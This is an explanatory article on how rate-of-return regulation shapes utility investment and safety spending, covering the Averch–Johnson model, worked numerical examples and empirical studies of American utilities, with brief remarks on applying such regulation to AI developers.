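# How rate-of-return regulation affects investment and safety spending, and what it might do to AI developers

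## How regulators decide what a utility may charge

Rate-of-return regulation, also called cost-of-service regulation, limits the prices charged by companies that face little or no competition, such as electricity and gas networks. A regulator lets the company charge enough to recover its approved costs and earn a set return on its capital. Because customers pay for both, this method may affect what the company builds and how much it spends on safety.

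Economists have studied how rate-of-return regulation affects American utilities since at least the early 1960s. Proposals to regulate the developers of advanced AI as utilities now raise the same question for AI. These developers buy enormous amounts of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Critics also fear that developers are racing, meaning that they cut safety work or testing time because they worry a rival will get ahead. A limit on profit might remove some of the reason to race. It might also give developers a reason to buy compute they don't otherwise need, if compute is the capital on which they earn their return.

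The usual argument for regulating electricity is that building a second network of wires down every street would waste money. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the resulting bargain, in which a state gives one utility a monopoly over a territory, requires it to serve everyone there, and in exchange controls its prices and investment. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) reports that about three quarters of American customers buy from investor-owned utilities of this kind. State commissions regulate these utilities.

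### The formula

The commission's main task is to work out the revenue requirement, the total that the utility may collect from customers in a year. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of state utility regulators, gives a formula that amounts to this:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages, fuel, insurance and maintenance contracts. Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years it serves customers. The rate base is the depreciated value of the capital on which the firm may earn a return, and the allowed return is the percentage of the rate base that the regulator builds into prices.

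Suppose a utility may earn 8% on a rate base of $5 billion, or $400 million a year. Operating costs of $1 billion, depreciation of $200 million and taxes of $100 million bring its revenue requirement to $1.7 billion. If the commission expects the utility to sell 17 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

All the profit in that sum is in the last term. An extra dollar of wages raises revenue by a dollar but adds nothing to earnings. Depreciation adds no profit either. The guide *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018) calls it the return *of* capital, as opposed to the return *on* capital. Depreciation also shrinks the rate base, so a utility has to keep investing to keep its profits steady. If our utility builds nothing for a year, customers pay back $200 million of its capital, the rate base falls to $4.8 billion and the return falls to $384 million.

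### The allowed return and the cost of capital

Utilities typically raise about half their money from lenders and half from shareholders. The 8% in the example could be the average of 6% interest on debt and a 10% return on equity, the money shareholders put in. Actual figures are slightly lower. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid*, a paper that defends the present system, reports averages since 2020 of 9.69% on equity and 7.12% overall for American electric utilities.

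The regulator tries to set the allowed return equal to the cost of capital, which is the return investors require to fund the firm. The cost of debt is fairly easy to determine because the utility's bonds carry a known interest rate. The cost of equity is harder because no contract specifies the return shareholders require. Expert witnesses for the utility and for its customers estimate it using financial models with rival assumptions. One common model values the future earnings of a comparable company; another starts from the yield on government bonds and adds a premium for the utility's risk. The regulator considers all the estimates and then uses its judgment.

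The return gap is the allowed return minus the cost of capital. If the gap is zero, a utility has no financial reason to prefer capital spending to operating spending. For this reason, regulators' manuals recommend setting the return on equity equal to its cost (Cappers, 2026, *Rates, Returns, and Regulation*). If the gap is positive, every extra dollar of capital is profitable. In theory, a firm in this position uses more capital per worker than would minimise cost, which is known as the Averch–Johnson effect. Some economists would still accept a small positive gap to encourage efficiency and innovation or to make sure that needed equipment gets built.

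Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that, over the past three decades, American regulators have set equity returns one to five percentage points above the cost of equity. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure replies that utilities are not guaranteed the authorised return and have lately been earning less than it. This is a fair point about total profits, but it shows only that the gap between returns and the cost of equity is narrower than the authorised figures suggest, not that it has closed.

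### The rate case and the time between cases

Commissions set prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility files its costs, usually for a single "test year" used to represent the years ahead. Commission staff and customer groups challenge the figures, witnesses testify and face cross-examination, and the commission decides, unless the parties settle first. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), in *Electric Utility Distribution Costs*, counted $18.2 billion of requested increases in 2025, the most since the mid-1980s after adjusting for inflation. Over the five years to 2025, regulators approved 64% of the money utilities asked for, up from 52% in the previous two decades. The increase could reflect better-argued requests or weaker scrutiny.

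Prices then stay fixed until the next case, an interval economists call regulatory lag. Suppose our utility cuts its operating costs from $1 billion to $970 million. It keeps the $30 million a year until the commission resets prices. If costs rise to $1.05 billion instead, shareholders absorb the extra $50 million a year. So a utility can profit by spending less on operations than the commission expected, and lag is one of the main reasons a regulated firm has to control its costs.

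The pressure is uneven, though, because the utility can usually influence when the next case begins. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the time between cases is longer when the existing return suits the company than when it does not.

A pass-through clause, also called a rider, tracker or adjustment clause, lets a utility recover a particular cost from customers without waiting for a rate case, usually with no profit added. Fuel is the standard example. *Careful Management Of Cost Trackers* (2025), by the energy research group RMI, describes trackers as meant for costs that are volatile, beyond the utility's control and large enough to threaten its finances. Each year the regulator compares what the utility collected with what it prudently spent and corrects for any difference.

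The drawback is that a company that is sure of getting its money back has less reason to spend it carefully. NARUC's manual acknowledges this, and adds that surcharges for infrastructure can lead utilities to spend more on it than they otherwise would. But these surcharges, such as Pennsylvania's for local distribution systems, also let a utility replace ageing equipment without waiting years for payment. A tracker can therefore speed up safety repairs while weakening control over their price.

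The commission checks a utility's costs through a prudence review, asking whether the company spent the money sensibly and needed equipment of that size and type. It can refuse to let the company recover a cost that fails the test, which is called a disallowance. Commissions generally presume that an operating expense is necessary and prudent and cut it only on evidence to the contrary, though most refuse political lobbying, charitable gifts and image advertising outright. A capital asset usually must also be "used and useful", which in most cases keeps a half-built plant out of the rate base. Wiser and colleagues consider prudence reviews a real restraint on both overbuilding and careless spending, but a limited one, because the utility knows far more about its own system than a thinly staffed commission does.

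American courts limit how regulators may set a utility's prices. In *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a utility may earn what businesses of similar risk in the same region earn, but has no constitutional right to the profits of "speculative ventures". In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944), the Court held that regulators may use any method as long as the resulting prices are just and reasonable. State regulators still work from both decisions. In July 2026, NARUC's *Resolution Regarding Sound Public Utility Ratemaking Principles* restated their consequence, which is that a utility gets an opportunity to earn its return but no guarantee.

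### Price caps

The main alternative is the price cap. The regulator limits prices for several years, commonly five, and lets that limit rise each year by inflation minus an efficiency factor. With inflation at 3% and a factor of 1%, prices may rise by 2%, whatever happens to the firm's costs. The economist Stephen Littlechild designed the system in the 1980s for Britain's privatised utilities. It deliberately lengthens regulatory lag, so until the next review the firm keeps any savings beyond those expected and bears any overruns. American commissions get part of this effect from multi-year rate plans, which use a formula or a forecast to set prices for several years ahead.

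### One safety measure, four outcomes

Suppose our utility is considering a safety measure that costs $100 million. The measure prevents the same accidents in every version below, and the versions differ only in how its cost enters prices. The figures are again invented and leave out income tax.

Suppose first that a safety measure consists of a year of inspections and tree trimming, and that the commission included $100 million for it in prices at the last rate case. If the utility does the work, it collects $100 million and spends $100 million, so its shareholders neither gain nor lose. If it skips the work, customers still pay the same price, and the utility keeps the $100 million unless the commission has ordered it to refund unspent money. A commission that notices may cut the allowance at the next rate case, but until then the saving looks the same as an efficiency gain.

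Suppose instead that an inspector finds a fault a few months after the rate case, and the repairs add $100 million in operating costs that nobody budgeted for. Prices are fixed, so shareholders pay the whole sum. The next rate case will not normally reimburse them, because it sets prices for the future, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bluefield* that a utility has no constitutional right to recover past losses through later rates. If the repairs recur every year, the utility can limit its losses by filing a new rate case. If a pass-through clause covers the repairs, shareholders neither lose nor gain.

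The result changes when the utility replaces the faulty equipment and treats the $100 million as capital. Assume that the new equipment lasts 20 years and enters the rate base as soon as it enters service. In the first year customers pay $13 million, made up of $5 million of depreciation and an 8% return. If investors require only 7%, the return gap is one percentage point. With half the capital in equity, that is two points on equity, well within the range that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate. Shareholders then receive $1 million more than investors require in the first year, and this surplus shrinks slightly each year as the equipment depreciates. Over 20 years the surplus totals $10.5 million, which is worth about $6.7 million today at a 7% discount rate.

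That gain disappears if the allowed return equals the cost of capital, and it becomes a loss of the same size if the allowed return is one point lower. A disallowance could cost the utility most of the $100 million. If the equipment enters service just after a rate case and the next one comes two years later, the utility forgoes about $23 million of revenue in present value, leaving the project with a net loss of roughly $16 million. So a utility has good reason to finish its projects shortly before a rate case, or to ask for a tracker.

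When the return exceeds the cost of capital, shareholders gain more if a utility replaces equipment than if it inspects and repairs it. RMI (2025) explains that a utility may likewise prefer one large power plant to a portfolio of small local resources, because shareholders earn a return on capital but not on operating costs, which customers reimburse. Companies therefore have a reason to dispute whether a cost counts as capital or as an operating expense, and they have long done so. In the *Hope* litigation, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, the gas company wanted its rate base to include about $12.6 million of old well-drilling costs that it had originally booked as operating expenses. Federal regulators refused because they held that customers would be paying for the same wells more than once.

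In the last case, the utility is under a five-year price cap, and the $100 million of repairs arises unplanned in the first year. Prices do not change and shareholders bear the whole cost, just as they would between rate cases. But if the repairs recur every year, shareholders can bear the cost for longer under the cap. A utility that can file early and get new prices within a year loses about $100 million, while one under the cap could lose $500 million before the review. If the regulator had foreseen the repairs and allowed for them in the cap, the firm would be in the same position as the utility whose prices already cover inspections, and it would also be tempted to skip the work.

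| How the $100 million reaches prices | Shareholders if the firm does the work | Shareholders if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost already in prices | No gain or loss | Gain $100 million |
| Operating cost that arises between rate cases | Lose $100 million | No gain or loss |
| Capital added to the rate base at once, with a one-point return gap | Gain about $6.7 million in present value | No gain or loss |
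| Unplanned operating cost under a price cap | Lose $100 million | No gain or loss |

The firm can afford the inspections because prices already include money for them, but it is still $100 million better off if it skips them, just as it is if it skips the unbudgeted repairs.

The table leaves out the cost of the accident itself. If the measure lowers the chance of a disaster by five percentage points, and the disaster would cost shareholders $1 billion, the measure is worth $50 million to them. That is too little to justify $100 million of unbudgeted repairs on financial grounds alone. The measure is worth still less to shareholders if customers would pay most of the disaster's cost, through higher insurance premiums or a pass-through clause, though the disaster would be just as large.

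## The Averch–Johnson model of a firm with a capped return

A utility with a positive return gap might add capital by serving more customers, which does no harm, or by buying equipment to do work that people could do more cheaply. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, predicted that a regulated firm would waste money on such equipment. They published the paper through RAND, an American research institute, and applied their model to the telephone and telegraph industry. A related 1963 analysis of natural gas pipelines, by the economist Stanislaw Wellisz, focused on prices. A pipeline company that charges too little when demand peaks needs more pipe, which enlarges its rate base.

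The Averch–Johnson model has a monopolist with two inputs, capital (K) and labour (L), where labour stands for all operating inputs. Each dollar of capital costs r a year, which is the cost of capital, and each worker costs w. Revenue, R, depends on how much the firm produces and therefore on K and L. The firm chooses K and L to maximise

profit = R − rK − wL

but the regulator caps its return on capital at the allowed return, s:

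(R − wL) / K ≤ s

The firm may collect at most wL + sK, which is the revenue requirement without depreciation and taxes. The model also leaves out regulatory lag, so the cap applies at every moment. Averch and Johnson's central proposition, as Corey (1971) quotes it, holds when s is above r but below the return the firm would earn without regulation.

### Why the firm uses too much capital

If the cap binds, R − wL equals sK, and profit simplifies to

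profit = (s − r)K

The firm controls neither s nor r, so it can raise its profit only by using more capital. Each addition of capital brings in less revenue than the one before, so the firm stops at the largest total on which it can still earn s.

The usual way to find that point is to maximise

R − rK − wL − λ(R − wL − sK)

Here λ is the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator let it collect one more dollar than the cap allows. It lies between 0 and 1 when the cap binds. Setting the derivatives with respect to L and K to zero gives two conditions:

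∂R/∂L = w

∂R/∂K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

Like an unregulated firm, the regulated firm hires labour until the last dollar of wages brings in exactly one dollar of revenue. An unregulated firm would stop buying capital when the last dollar brought in r a year. The regulated firm keeps buying past that point, as if capital were cheaper than it is, because s is above r and the right-hand side of the condition for capital is therefore below r.

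A firm produces at the lowest cost when the last dollar it spends on capital adds as much output as the last dollar it spends on labour. In the Averch–Johnson effect, the regulated firm treats capital as cheaper than it is, so it uses more capital and less labour than it would need to produce the same output at the lowest cost.

### A worked example

Let output be √(KL), so that doubling both inputs doubles output, and let demand be such that a 1% cut in price raises sales by about 2%. Price then falls with the square root of output, and revenue is

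R = A·K^¼·L^¼

where A is a constant that reflects the size of the market.

The derivative of R with respect to L is R/(4L). Setting it equal to w gives wL = R/4, so the firm spends a quarter of its revenue on labour. The other three quarters must equal sK if the firm is to earn exactly its allowed return. Dividing one result by the other gives

K/L = 3w/s

The cheapest way to produce any output with this technology is to spend equal amounts on capital and labour, which means K/L = w/r. The regulated firm's capital–labour ratio is therefore 3r/s times this. If the cost of capital is 8% and the allowed return is 10%, the firm uses 2.4 times as much capital per worker as it would if it minimised costs. In this example λ is 0.7, and the firm acts as if capital cost 3.3%.

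The firm's capital–labour ratio is 2.4 times the cost-minimising ratio, but its output costs only about 9.7% more than the minimum because the additional capital replaces some labour. When the ratio is k times the cost-minimising one, the firm's cost is (√k + 1/√k)/2 times the minimum, which is about 1.097 for k = 2.4.

In an invented example, an unregulated firm has sales of $1 billion a year. It spends $250 million on labour and another $250 million on financing $3.125 billion of capital, which leaves a profit of $500 million and a return on capital of 24% before financing costs. The regulator then caps the return at 10%. The price falls by 35%, output rises to 2.4 times its old level, and the firm uses $11.6 billion of capital and $387 million of labour a year. It could have produced the same output with $7.5 billion of capital and $600 million of labour. The firm therefore spends $330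 million a year financing extra capital to save $213 million on labour, which wastes $117 million a year.

Customers are still much better off than under the unregulated monopoly. But if the firm had used the cheapest methods under the same 10% cap, the price would have fallen by 44%.

### What happens as the allowed return falls

In the model, a smaller return gap produces a larger distortion, as Baumol and Klevorick (1970) explained in *Input Choices and Rate-of-Return Regulation*, their review of the early literature. Here is the same firm under different caps, with the cost of capital held at 8%.

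| Allowed return | Capital per worker, relative to the cheapest method | Capital | Cost above the minimum | Annual profit beyond the cost of capital | Price, relative to the unregulated monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.0 times | $3.1 billion | 0% | $500 million | 100% |
| 16% | 1.5 times | $5.7 billion | 2.1% | $459 million | 82% |
| 12% | 2.0 times | $8.8 billion | 6.1% | $354 million | 71% |
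| 10% | 2.4 times | $11.6 billion | 9.7% | $232 million | 65% |
| 9% | 2.7 times | $13.6 billion | 12.3% | $136 million | 61% |
| Just above 8% | Almost 3 times | $16.2 billion | 15.5% | Almost nothing | 58% |

The cap stops binding at 24%, or 3r, because the unregulated firm would earn that much anyway. The firm then has no reason to depart from the cheapest method. A tighter cap reduces the revenue the firm needs to earn its allowed return on each dollar of capital, so its revenue can support more capital. Because its profit is (s − r)K, the firm adds that capital as long as s is even slightly above r.

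Raising the allowed return from 10% to 12% would reduce the waste in the example, but customers would pay about 10% more, so less waste doesn't make a generous return good policy.

The firm also gains less from overusing capital as the cap approaches its cost of capital, even though the model predicts more overuse. With a 10% cap, our firm would make $198 million a year beyond its cost of capital if it used the cheapest methods and $232 million if it overused capital, so the bias is worth about $35 million a year. With a cap of 8.1%, the bias is worth less than $4 million. A firm might forgo that much to avoid an argument with its regulator, so a small practical obstacle could most easily prevent the largest distortions the model predicts.

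### Common misreadings

In 1970 the economist Edward Zajac showed that the Averch–Johnson model doesn't predict gold-plating, the purchase of equipment that serves no purpose, though people often call gold-plating the Averch–Johnson effect. Our firm uses all of its equipment, even though it has too much for its number of workers. The last dollar of capital brings in 3.3 cents a year, whereas useless equipment would bring in nothing. Because the firm has to earn 10% on everything in its rate base, it can support more capital in total if each piece contributes some revenue.

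In the basic model, the firm hires labour until an extra dollar of wages brings in an extra dollar of revenue. It therefore never reaches the point where selling more would reduce its revenue, and productive capital is a better purchase than unproductive capital. Lecture notes titled *The Averch-Johnson Effect* repeat a persistent misreading when they suggest that a regulated firm might buy unproductive capital to hold its output down, since selling more could reduce its revenue. Real utilities may still buy useless things, but the basic model doesn't explain why. One possible explanation is a regulator that reimburses every cost.

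In the model, regulation also does not always make a firm use more capital per worker or produce more than it would as an unregulated monopolist. Baumol and Klevorick noted that economists widely believed Averch and Johnson had proved that it does both.

Averch and Johnson compared the regulated firm's mix of capital and labour with the cheapest mix for producing the *same* output. An unregulated monopolist usually produces a different output, for which the cheapest mix may also be different. If producing on a larger scale takes relatively more workers, a regulated firm that expands can have less capital per worker than it had before regulation and still have more than the cheapest mix for its new output. The regulated firm does use more capital than the unregulated one, but it may cut so much labour that it produces less. In the example above, the regulated firm has more capital per worker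 and produces more than the unregulated monopolist, because the cheapest mix is the same at every scale and extra capital makes workers more productive.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the firm maximises. Baumol and Klevorick discuss a firm that maximises sales instead of profit, as it might if its executives care about the size of the company. A cap on its return makes that firm use more labour per unit of capital.

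### When the result fails

The result depends first on whether the firm can replace labour with capital. If every machine needs exactly one operator, the firm can put more capital to use only by producing more, so it expands without raising its unit cost above the minimum. This assumes that the regulator keeps idle machines out of the rate base, as the "used and useful" test is meant to do. Otherwise the firm might profit from buying machines that nobody operates, an exception to Zajac's result. How far chips can replace staff would likewise matter to any prediction about a regulated AI developer.

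The firm overuses capital only if the allowed return is also above the cost of capital. If the two are equal, the firm has no reason either to overuse capital or to choose the cheapest method. If the allowed return is lower, the firm would prefer to build as little as its duty to serve allows.

Regulatory lag weakens the bias because it lets the firm keep what it saves until the next rate case. If prices stayed fixed for a year and our firm could switch at once to the cheapest method of producing its current output, it would save $117 million in that year, more than the bias would earn it in three years. Actual utilities can't replace power stations with workers so quickly, and the next rate case would take future savings into account. Still, a long interval between cases gives the firm a good reason to choose cheaper methods when it replaces old equipment.

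The basic model also assumes that the firm knows its future revenue. In practice, a power station may last for 40 years, and demand may turn out lower than expected. A manager who dislikes risk may prefer hiring workers to buying equipment, because the firm can later reduce its workforce but can't resell the equipment. A return gap of two percentage points might not change that manager's mind.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the regulator will keep allowing the promised return after the firm has spent its money. Once a plant exists, the regulator can cut prices without losing the plant, because the firm will keep running it as long as revenue covers operating costs. A firm that expects this will hesitate to build. In the example, a one-in-five chance each year that the regulator allows no return would reduce the expected return from 10% to 8%. The return gap would then be zero,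 and any greater risk would make new capital unprofitable.

Besanko and Spulber (1992), in *Sequential-Equilibrium Investment by Regulated Firms*, study a regulator that can't commit to a pricing policy and sets prices only after seeing what the firm has built. If the regulator knows everything the firm knows, the firm invests too little. The shortfall is smaller when the firm has private information, because the regulator then learns something from the size of the firm's investment. In that case the allowed return varies with the amount the firm invests, whereas Averch and Johnson's model applies a single allowed return to every investment.

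The two models make opposite predictions about capital mainly because they make opposite assumptions about whether the firm can rely on its allowed return. A utility may build too little if its regulator has a history of large disallowances, and too much if its regulator reliably allows a return above the cost of capital. Theory alone can't establish which problem is more common.

### Entering other markets at a loss

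Averch and Johnson also made a less well-known claim, that a regulated firm has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets even if it loses money there in the long run. It may drive out lower-cost rivals or discourage them from entering. The same incentive can exist in unregulated competitive markets, because it requires only that the capital in the new market counts towards the same rate base.

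Suppose our firm invests $1 billion in a competitive market and earns only 5% on it. This brings in $50 million a year, but the capital costs $80 million, so the firm loses $30 million there. However, the 10% cap applies to the whole company, so it may now earn another $100 million a year. The new business supplies only half of that. The firm can therefore raise its monopoly price by about 2% and earn the other $50 million from its captive customers, on top of a 10% return on the capital that serves them. After it adjusts its monopoly output and equipment, its total profit is about $5 million higher than before.

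A small investment in the new market benefits the firm if it earns more than about 3.3%, the same as the apparent cost of capital in the original example. A rival whose investors require 8% may be unable to match the firm's prices, even if the rival is more efficient.

The firm could escape the cap completely if it had $21.9 billion of competitive business earning exactly 8%. It could then charge the full monopoly price again and still report a 10% return for the whole company.

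American regulators took this possibility seriously. *Open Entry and Cross-Subsidization in Regulated Markets* (Baseman, 1981) recounts how the Federal Communications Commission examined whether AT&T could raise prices in its monopoly long-distance telephone services to pay for "unfair" competition elsewhere.

*Intra-Firm Subsidization and Regulation* (Grawe, 1983), a working paper from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, calls Averch and Johnson's claim an unproven conjecture and then demonstrates it. Grawe also found that the incentive doesn't depend on rewarding capital in particular. In one example, the regulator limits the firm's total revenue to 2.5 times its total cost. The firm enters a competitive market and sells more there than an efficient rival would, until the last unit costs it more than twice the price. It loses a little money in that market but regains more than two thirds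 of the profit that regulation took away.

This behaviour differs from predatory pricing, in which a company accepts temporary losses so that it can raise prices after its rivals have gone. Grawe's firm doesn't need its rivals to leave, because it recovers its losses each year through the higher prices they justify in the monopoly market. Entering another market also reduces the Averch–Johnson effect in the original one, since the firm can enlarge its rate base elsewhere. In the $1 billion example, the capital that serves monopoly customers falls from $11.6 billion to $10.9 billion.

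Regulators can respond by restricting the firm to its original business or by examining the costs of each product separately. Grawe observed that they would surely notice if AT&T began growing wheat in Nebraska and charged the expense to telephone customers. Dividing the costs fairly is much harder when the same equipment serves both the monopoly and the competitive market. But a complete ban on new products removes the firm's reason to look for technology that could supply several services more cheaply together than separately.

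## Tests of overinvestment in American electric and gas utilities

The Averch–Johnson model predicts that a regulated utility owns more capital than it needs to produce its output at the lowest cost. Economists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly on American electric utilities, and their results conflict. The best recent evidence suggests that generous returns lead utilities to own slightly more capital. Customers lose much more from paying those returns on capital the utilities would own anyway than from the extra capital.

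### Power plants in the 1970s

Most of the early tests examined power generation, where a company can substitute one input for another. For instance, a more expensive boiler may burn less fuel per kilowatt-hour.

One method was to estimate a production function, which gives the output a plant can produce from any combination of capital, labour and fuel. Researchers could then calculate how much electricity the last dollar spent on each input produced. Suppose the last dollar of capital produced 20 kilowatt-hours and the last dollar of fuel produced 30. Moving a dollar from capital to fuel would have produced 10 more kilowatt-hours at the same cost, so the plant had too much capital.

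The other method was to estimate a cost function, which relates total cost to output and input prices, then add a measure of how strict the regulator is and check whether costs change with it. Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, did this for electricity generation with three measures of regulators' policy on returns. Lower allowed returns were associated with higher costs and a larger share of costs going to capital.

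Petersen's test is demanding because it checks the model's least intuitive prediction, that the distortion grows as the allowed return falls towards the cost of capital. But the causation could also run the other way, if regulators respond to a utility's high costs by cutting its return.

Several other studies found that utilities used too much capital. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) lists Courville and Spann (1974) and Cowing (1978) among them, and Hayashi and Trapani (1976) reached the same conclusion. But Boyes (1976) and Nelson and Wohar (1983) found no significant overuse of capital.

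These tests require the allowed return, but most of them used the return that utilities actually earned. Rothwell and Eastman (1986), in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, compared the two figures for each state from 1973 to 1982. They were about equal in 1973, but by 1981 utilities were earning 1.4 percentage points less than regulators allowed. Rothwell and Eastman conclude that using the earned return biases a test towards finding the Averch–Johnson effect. This weakens studies of the late 1970s, but it can't explain what Spann and Petersen found, since they published in 1974 and 1975 and must have used earlier data.

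Those years were also a poor time to look for the effect. By Rothwell and Eastman's market-based measure, the allowed return was 0.8 percentage points below the cost of capital in 1980 and 1.8 points below it in 1981, which gives a utility a reason to build too little. Their other measure, based on the returns utilities had recently earned on equity, shows no shortfall, so whether the allowed return was below the cost of capital depends on how researchers estimate that cost.

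According to Rothwell and Eastman, most of the tests assumed that the average utility earned exactly its allowed return and that this return was above its cost of capital. Without evidence of both, a study that finds too much capital hasn't shown that regulation caused it. A utility may also have spare plant because demand grew more slowly than it expected, or because it needs enough capacity to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year.

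### Joskow's alternative

Averch and Johnson assumed in their model that the regulator enforces the cap on returns all the time. The economist Paul Joskow questioned this assumption in 1974. He argued that commissions mainly want to avoid "conflict and criticism", and that customers complain about rising prices, not about profits, so a commission leaves a utility alone as long as it doesn't ask for a price increase.

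Joskow expected the Averch–Johnson effect to matter mainly when costs are rising. When costs are falling, a utility can hold its price steady and keep whatever it saves, so it has good reason to produce cheaply. When costs are rising, it has to ask for higher prices, and each request leads the commission to review its return.

Israilevich and Kowalewski tested the two accounts in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They studied Ohio's seven major electric utilities from 1965 to 1982. All seven burned coal and had the same regulator, which made them easier to compare than utilities in different states. Their rate cases fit Joskow's account well. The companies rarely asked for a hearing in the late 1960s, when their average costs were falling, but often asked for one after the oil shock of the mid-1970s.

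The statistical test is less convincing. Israilevich and Kowalewski estimated the input prices at which each company's actual mix of capital, labour and fuel would have been the cheapest. They calculated how much the company would have saved by basing its mix on market prices instead. This waste should be the same throughout the period on the Averch–Johnson view, but greater after 1973 on Joskow's.

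They estimated that regulation raised costs by an average of 67% in 1965–73 and 83% in 1974–82, and concluded that Joskow was right. But Joskow's account implies little waste in the first period and a clear increase in the second. Their estimate was already 62% in 1965 and rose steadily to 74% in 1973 and 87% in 1982, a trend that could have many other causes.

The estimates are also too large to accept uncritically. Atkinson and Halvorsen, who developed the method, had estimated the waste at 9% in a sample of utilities from 1970. Israilevich and Kowalewski suggest their figure is higher because it includes the cost of slower technical progress. Yet they found that regulation slowed progress more in the first period than in the second, which contradicts Joskow. Their figures also imply that the companies acted as if labour were far cheaper relative to capital than it was. That would lead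 them to employ too many workers, the reverse of the Averch–Johnson effect.

### The size of the return gap

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis avoid some of these problems by following whole companies from 1980 to 2022. They use about 3,600 rate cases, covering all the major investor-owned electric and gas utilities in the United States. Each case normally records the return on equity the regulator allowed, so they don't have to infer it from earnings.

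They still have to estimate the cost of equity. Their main method is the capital asset pricing model, which regulators also use:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general, and β measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. Utility shares are steadier than most, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central estimates of β mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

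The formula's result depends heavily on the period used to estimate the market risk premium. In January 2018 ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 2.58%. The average market risk premium was 5.2% over the previous 25 years, 7.3% over the previous 75 and 14.8% over the previous five. With a β of 0.75, these give a cost of equity of 6.5%, 8.1% or 13.7%. An allowed return of 9.7% would be generous by the first two figures and much too low by the third.

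In Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's central estimate, the gap on equity was 2.0 percentage points in 1998, slightly negative in 2006, 4.2 points in 2018 and 2.3 points in 2022. Under assumptions that raise the estimated cost of equity, the gap since 1998 is still 0.5 to 2 points, and under assumptions that lower it, the gap is 3 to 5 points.

The high-cost version also implies that the allowed return was 4.8 points below the cost of equity in 1982. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find large shortfalls in the 1980s and 1990s implausible, because utilities kept investing heavily. Their objection is reasonable but not decisive, since Rothwell and Eastman also found a shortfall at the start of the 1980s, and a utility with a duty to serve can't simply stop building when its return is poor.

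Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also compare allowed returns with bond yields, using the gap in January 1995 as a baseline. The gap between allowed returns and Treasury yields has since widened by about two to four percentage points. This method can show that returns have become more generous, but not that they are too high, because it assumes that they were right in 1995.

American regulators have also usually allowed higher returns than British ones, by up to four percentage points. British networks still attract investors, but the two countries' utilities and tax systems differ too much for an American commission to simply copy the British rate.

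Utilities show little sign of the greater risk that could justify a wider gap. The median credit rating of American electric utilities is A−, as it was throughout the 1990s. Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *Regulated equity returns*, examined the utilities' debt, the risk of their shares and the market risk premium, and found that none of these explained the trend. They suggest that regulators are reluctant to allow returns on equity below 10%. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions often choose round numbers, which suggests that they rely more on rules of thumb than on careful estimates.

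### How utilities use the timing of rate cases

Joskow's observation that companies choose when to file has held up better than the rest of the Ohio test. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that each additional year between rate cases is associated with a gap 0.14 percentage points wider. Interest rates fell for most of the period, which could explain part of this, because a longer interval between cases would then widen the gap whatever the company intended.

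The result of their second test is harder to explain away. When Treasury yields rise or fall by one point, allowed returns eventually move by about half a point in the same direction, but they rise faster than they fall. Economists call this pattern "rockets and feathers" and know it best from petrol stations, which raise prices quickly when oil prices rise and lower them slowly when oil prices fall. Utilities would produce this pattern if they filed for new rates promptly when their cost of capital rose and waited when it fell. But the test can't account for a permanent gap, because the statistical model assumes that increases and decreases have the same eventual effect.

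Joskow's view of regulators' motives also has some support. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's estimates suggest that the gap is about 0.2 points narrower when wholesale energy prices are twice as high, though the statistical evidence is weak. Commissions may be more generous to shareholders when fuel is cheap and customers are less likely to notice. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that the allowed return on equity was about 0.3 points lower in cases that commissions decided after full litigation than in cases that the parties settled.

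### Whether higher returns lead to more capital

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis measure the effect on investment by comparing each utility with itself from one rate case to the next. They test whether a utility's capital grew faster when its return gap widened more than other utilities' gaps did. This removes the effects of permanent differences between companies and of any trend that affects all of them, such as a national fall in interest rates.

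In the March 2025 version of the paper, one additional percentage point of return on equity is associated with 3–4% more capital. The estimate is 2–4% in the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in July 2026. The 2026 abstract is also more cautious, replacing the claim that higher returns "increase" capital with the claim that they "correspond" to an increase.

The result depends on how one measures the gap. The table gives the March 2025 estimates for all eight measures. Asterisks mark effects on capital that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column gives annual averages for 1992–2022 in 2019 dollars.

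| What the allowed return is compared with | Gap in 2022 (percentage points) | Extra capital for each point of gap | Excess cost to customers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital asset pricing model, central version | 2.3 | 1.6%* | $7.2 billion |
| Same model, assumptions that lower the cost of equity | 4.0 | 3.6%* | $10.6 billion |
| Same model, assumptions that raise it | 1.2 | 3.2%* | $3.1 billion |
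| Treasury bonds | 2.7 | 3.4%* | $7.1 billion |
| Treasury bonds, with returns following half of each change in yields | 0.1 | 1.7% | $2.0 billion |
| Corporate bonds with the utility's credit rating | 2.8 | 1.1% | $6.3 billion |
| The utility's own allowed return on debt | 2.0 | 0.7% | $1.9 billion |
| British regulators' decisions | 3.7 | 0.6% | $3.8 billion |

All eight effects are positive, but only four are significant, and three of those come from nearly the same test, because the two alternative versions of the pricing model hold the market risk premium and the underlying risk of utility assets constant and so move almost in step with Treasury yields. The central version, which lets both vary from year to year, gives an effect half as large as the one from the Treasury comparison, which the headline figure is based on.

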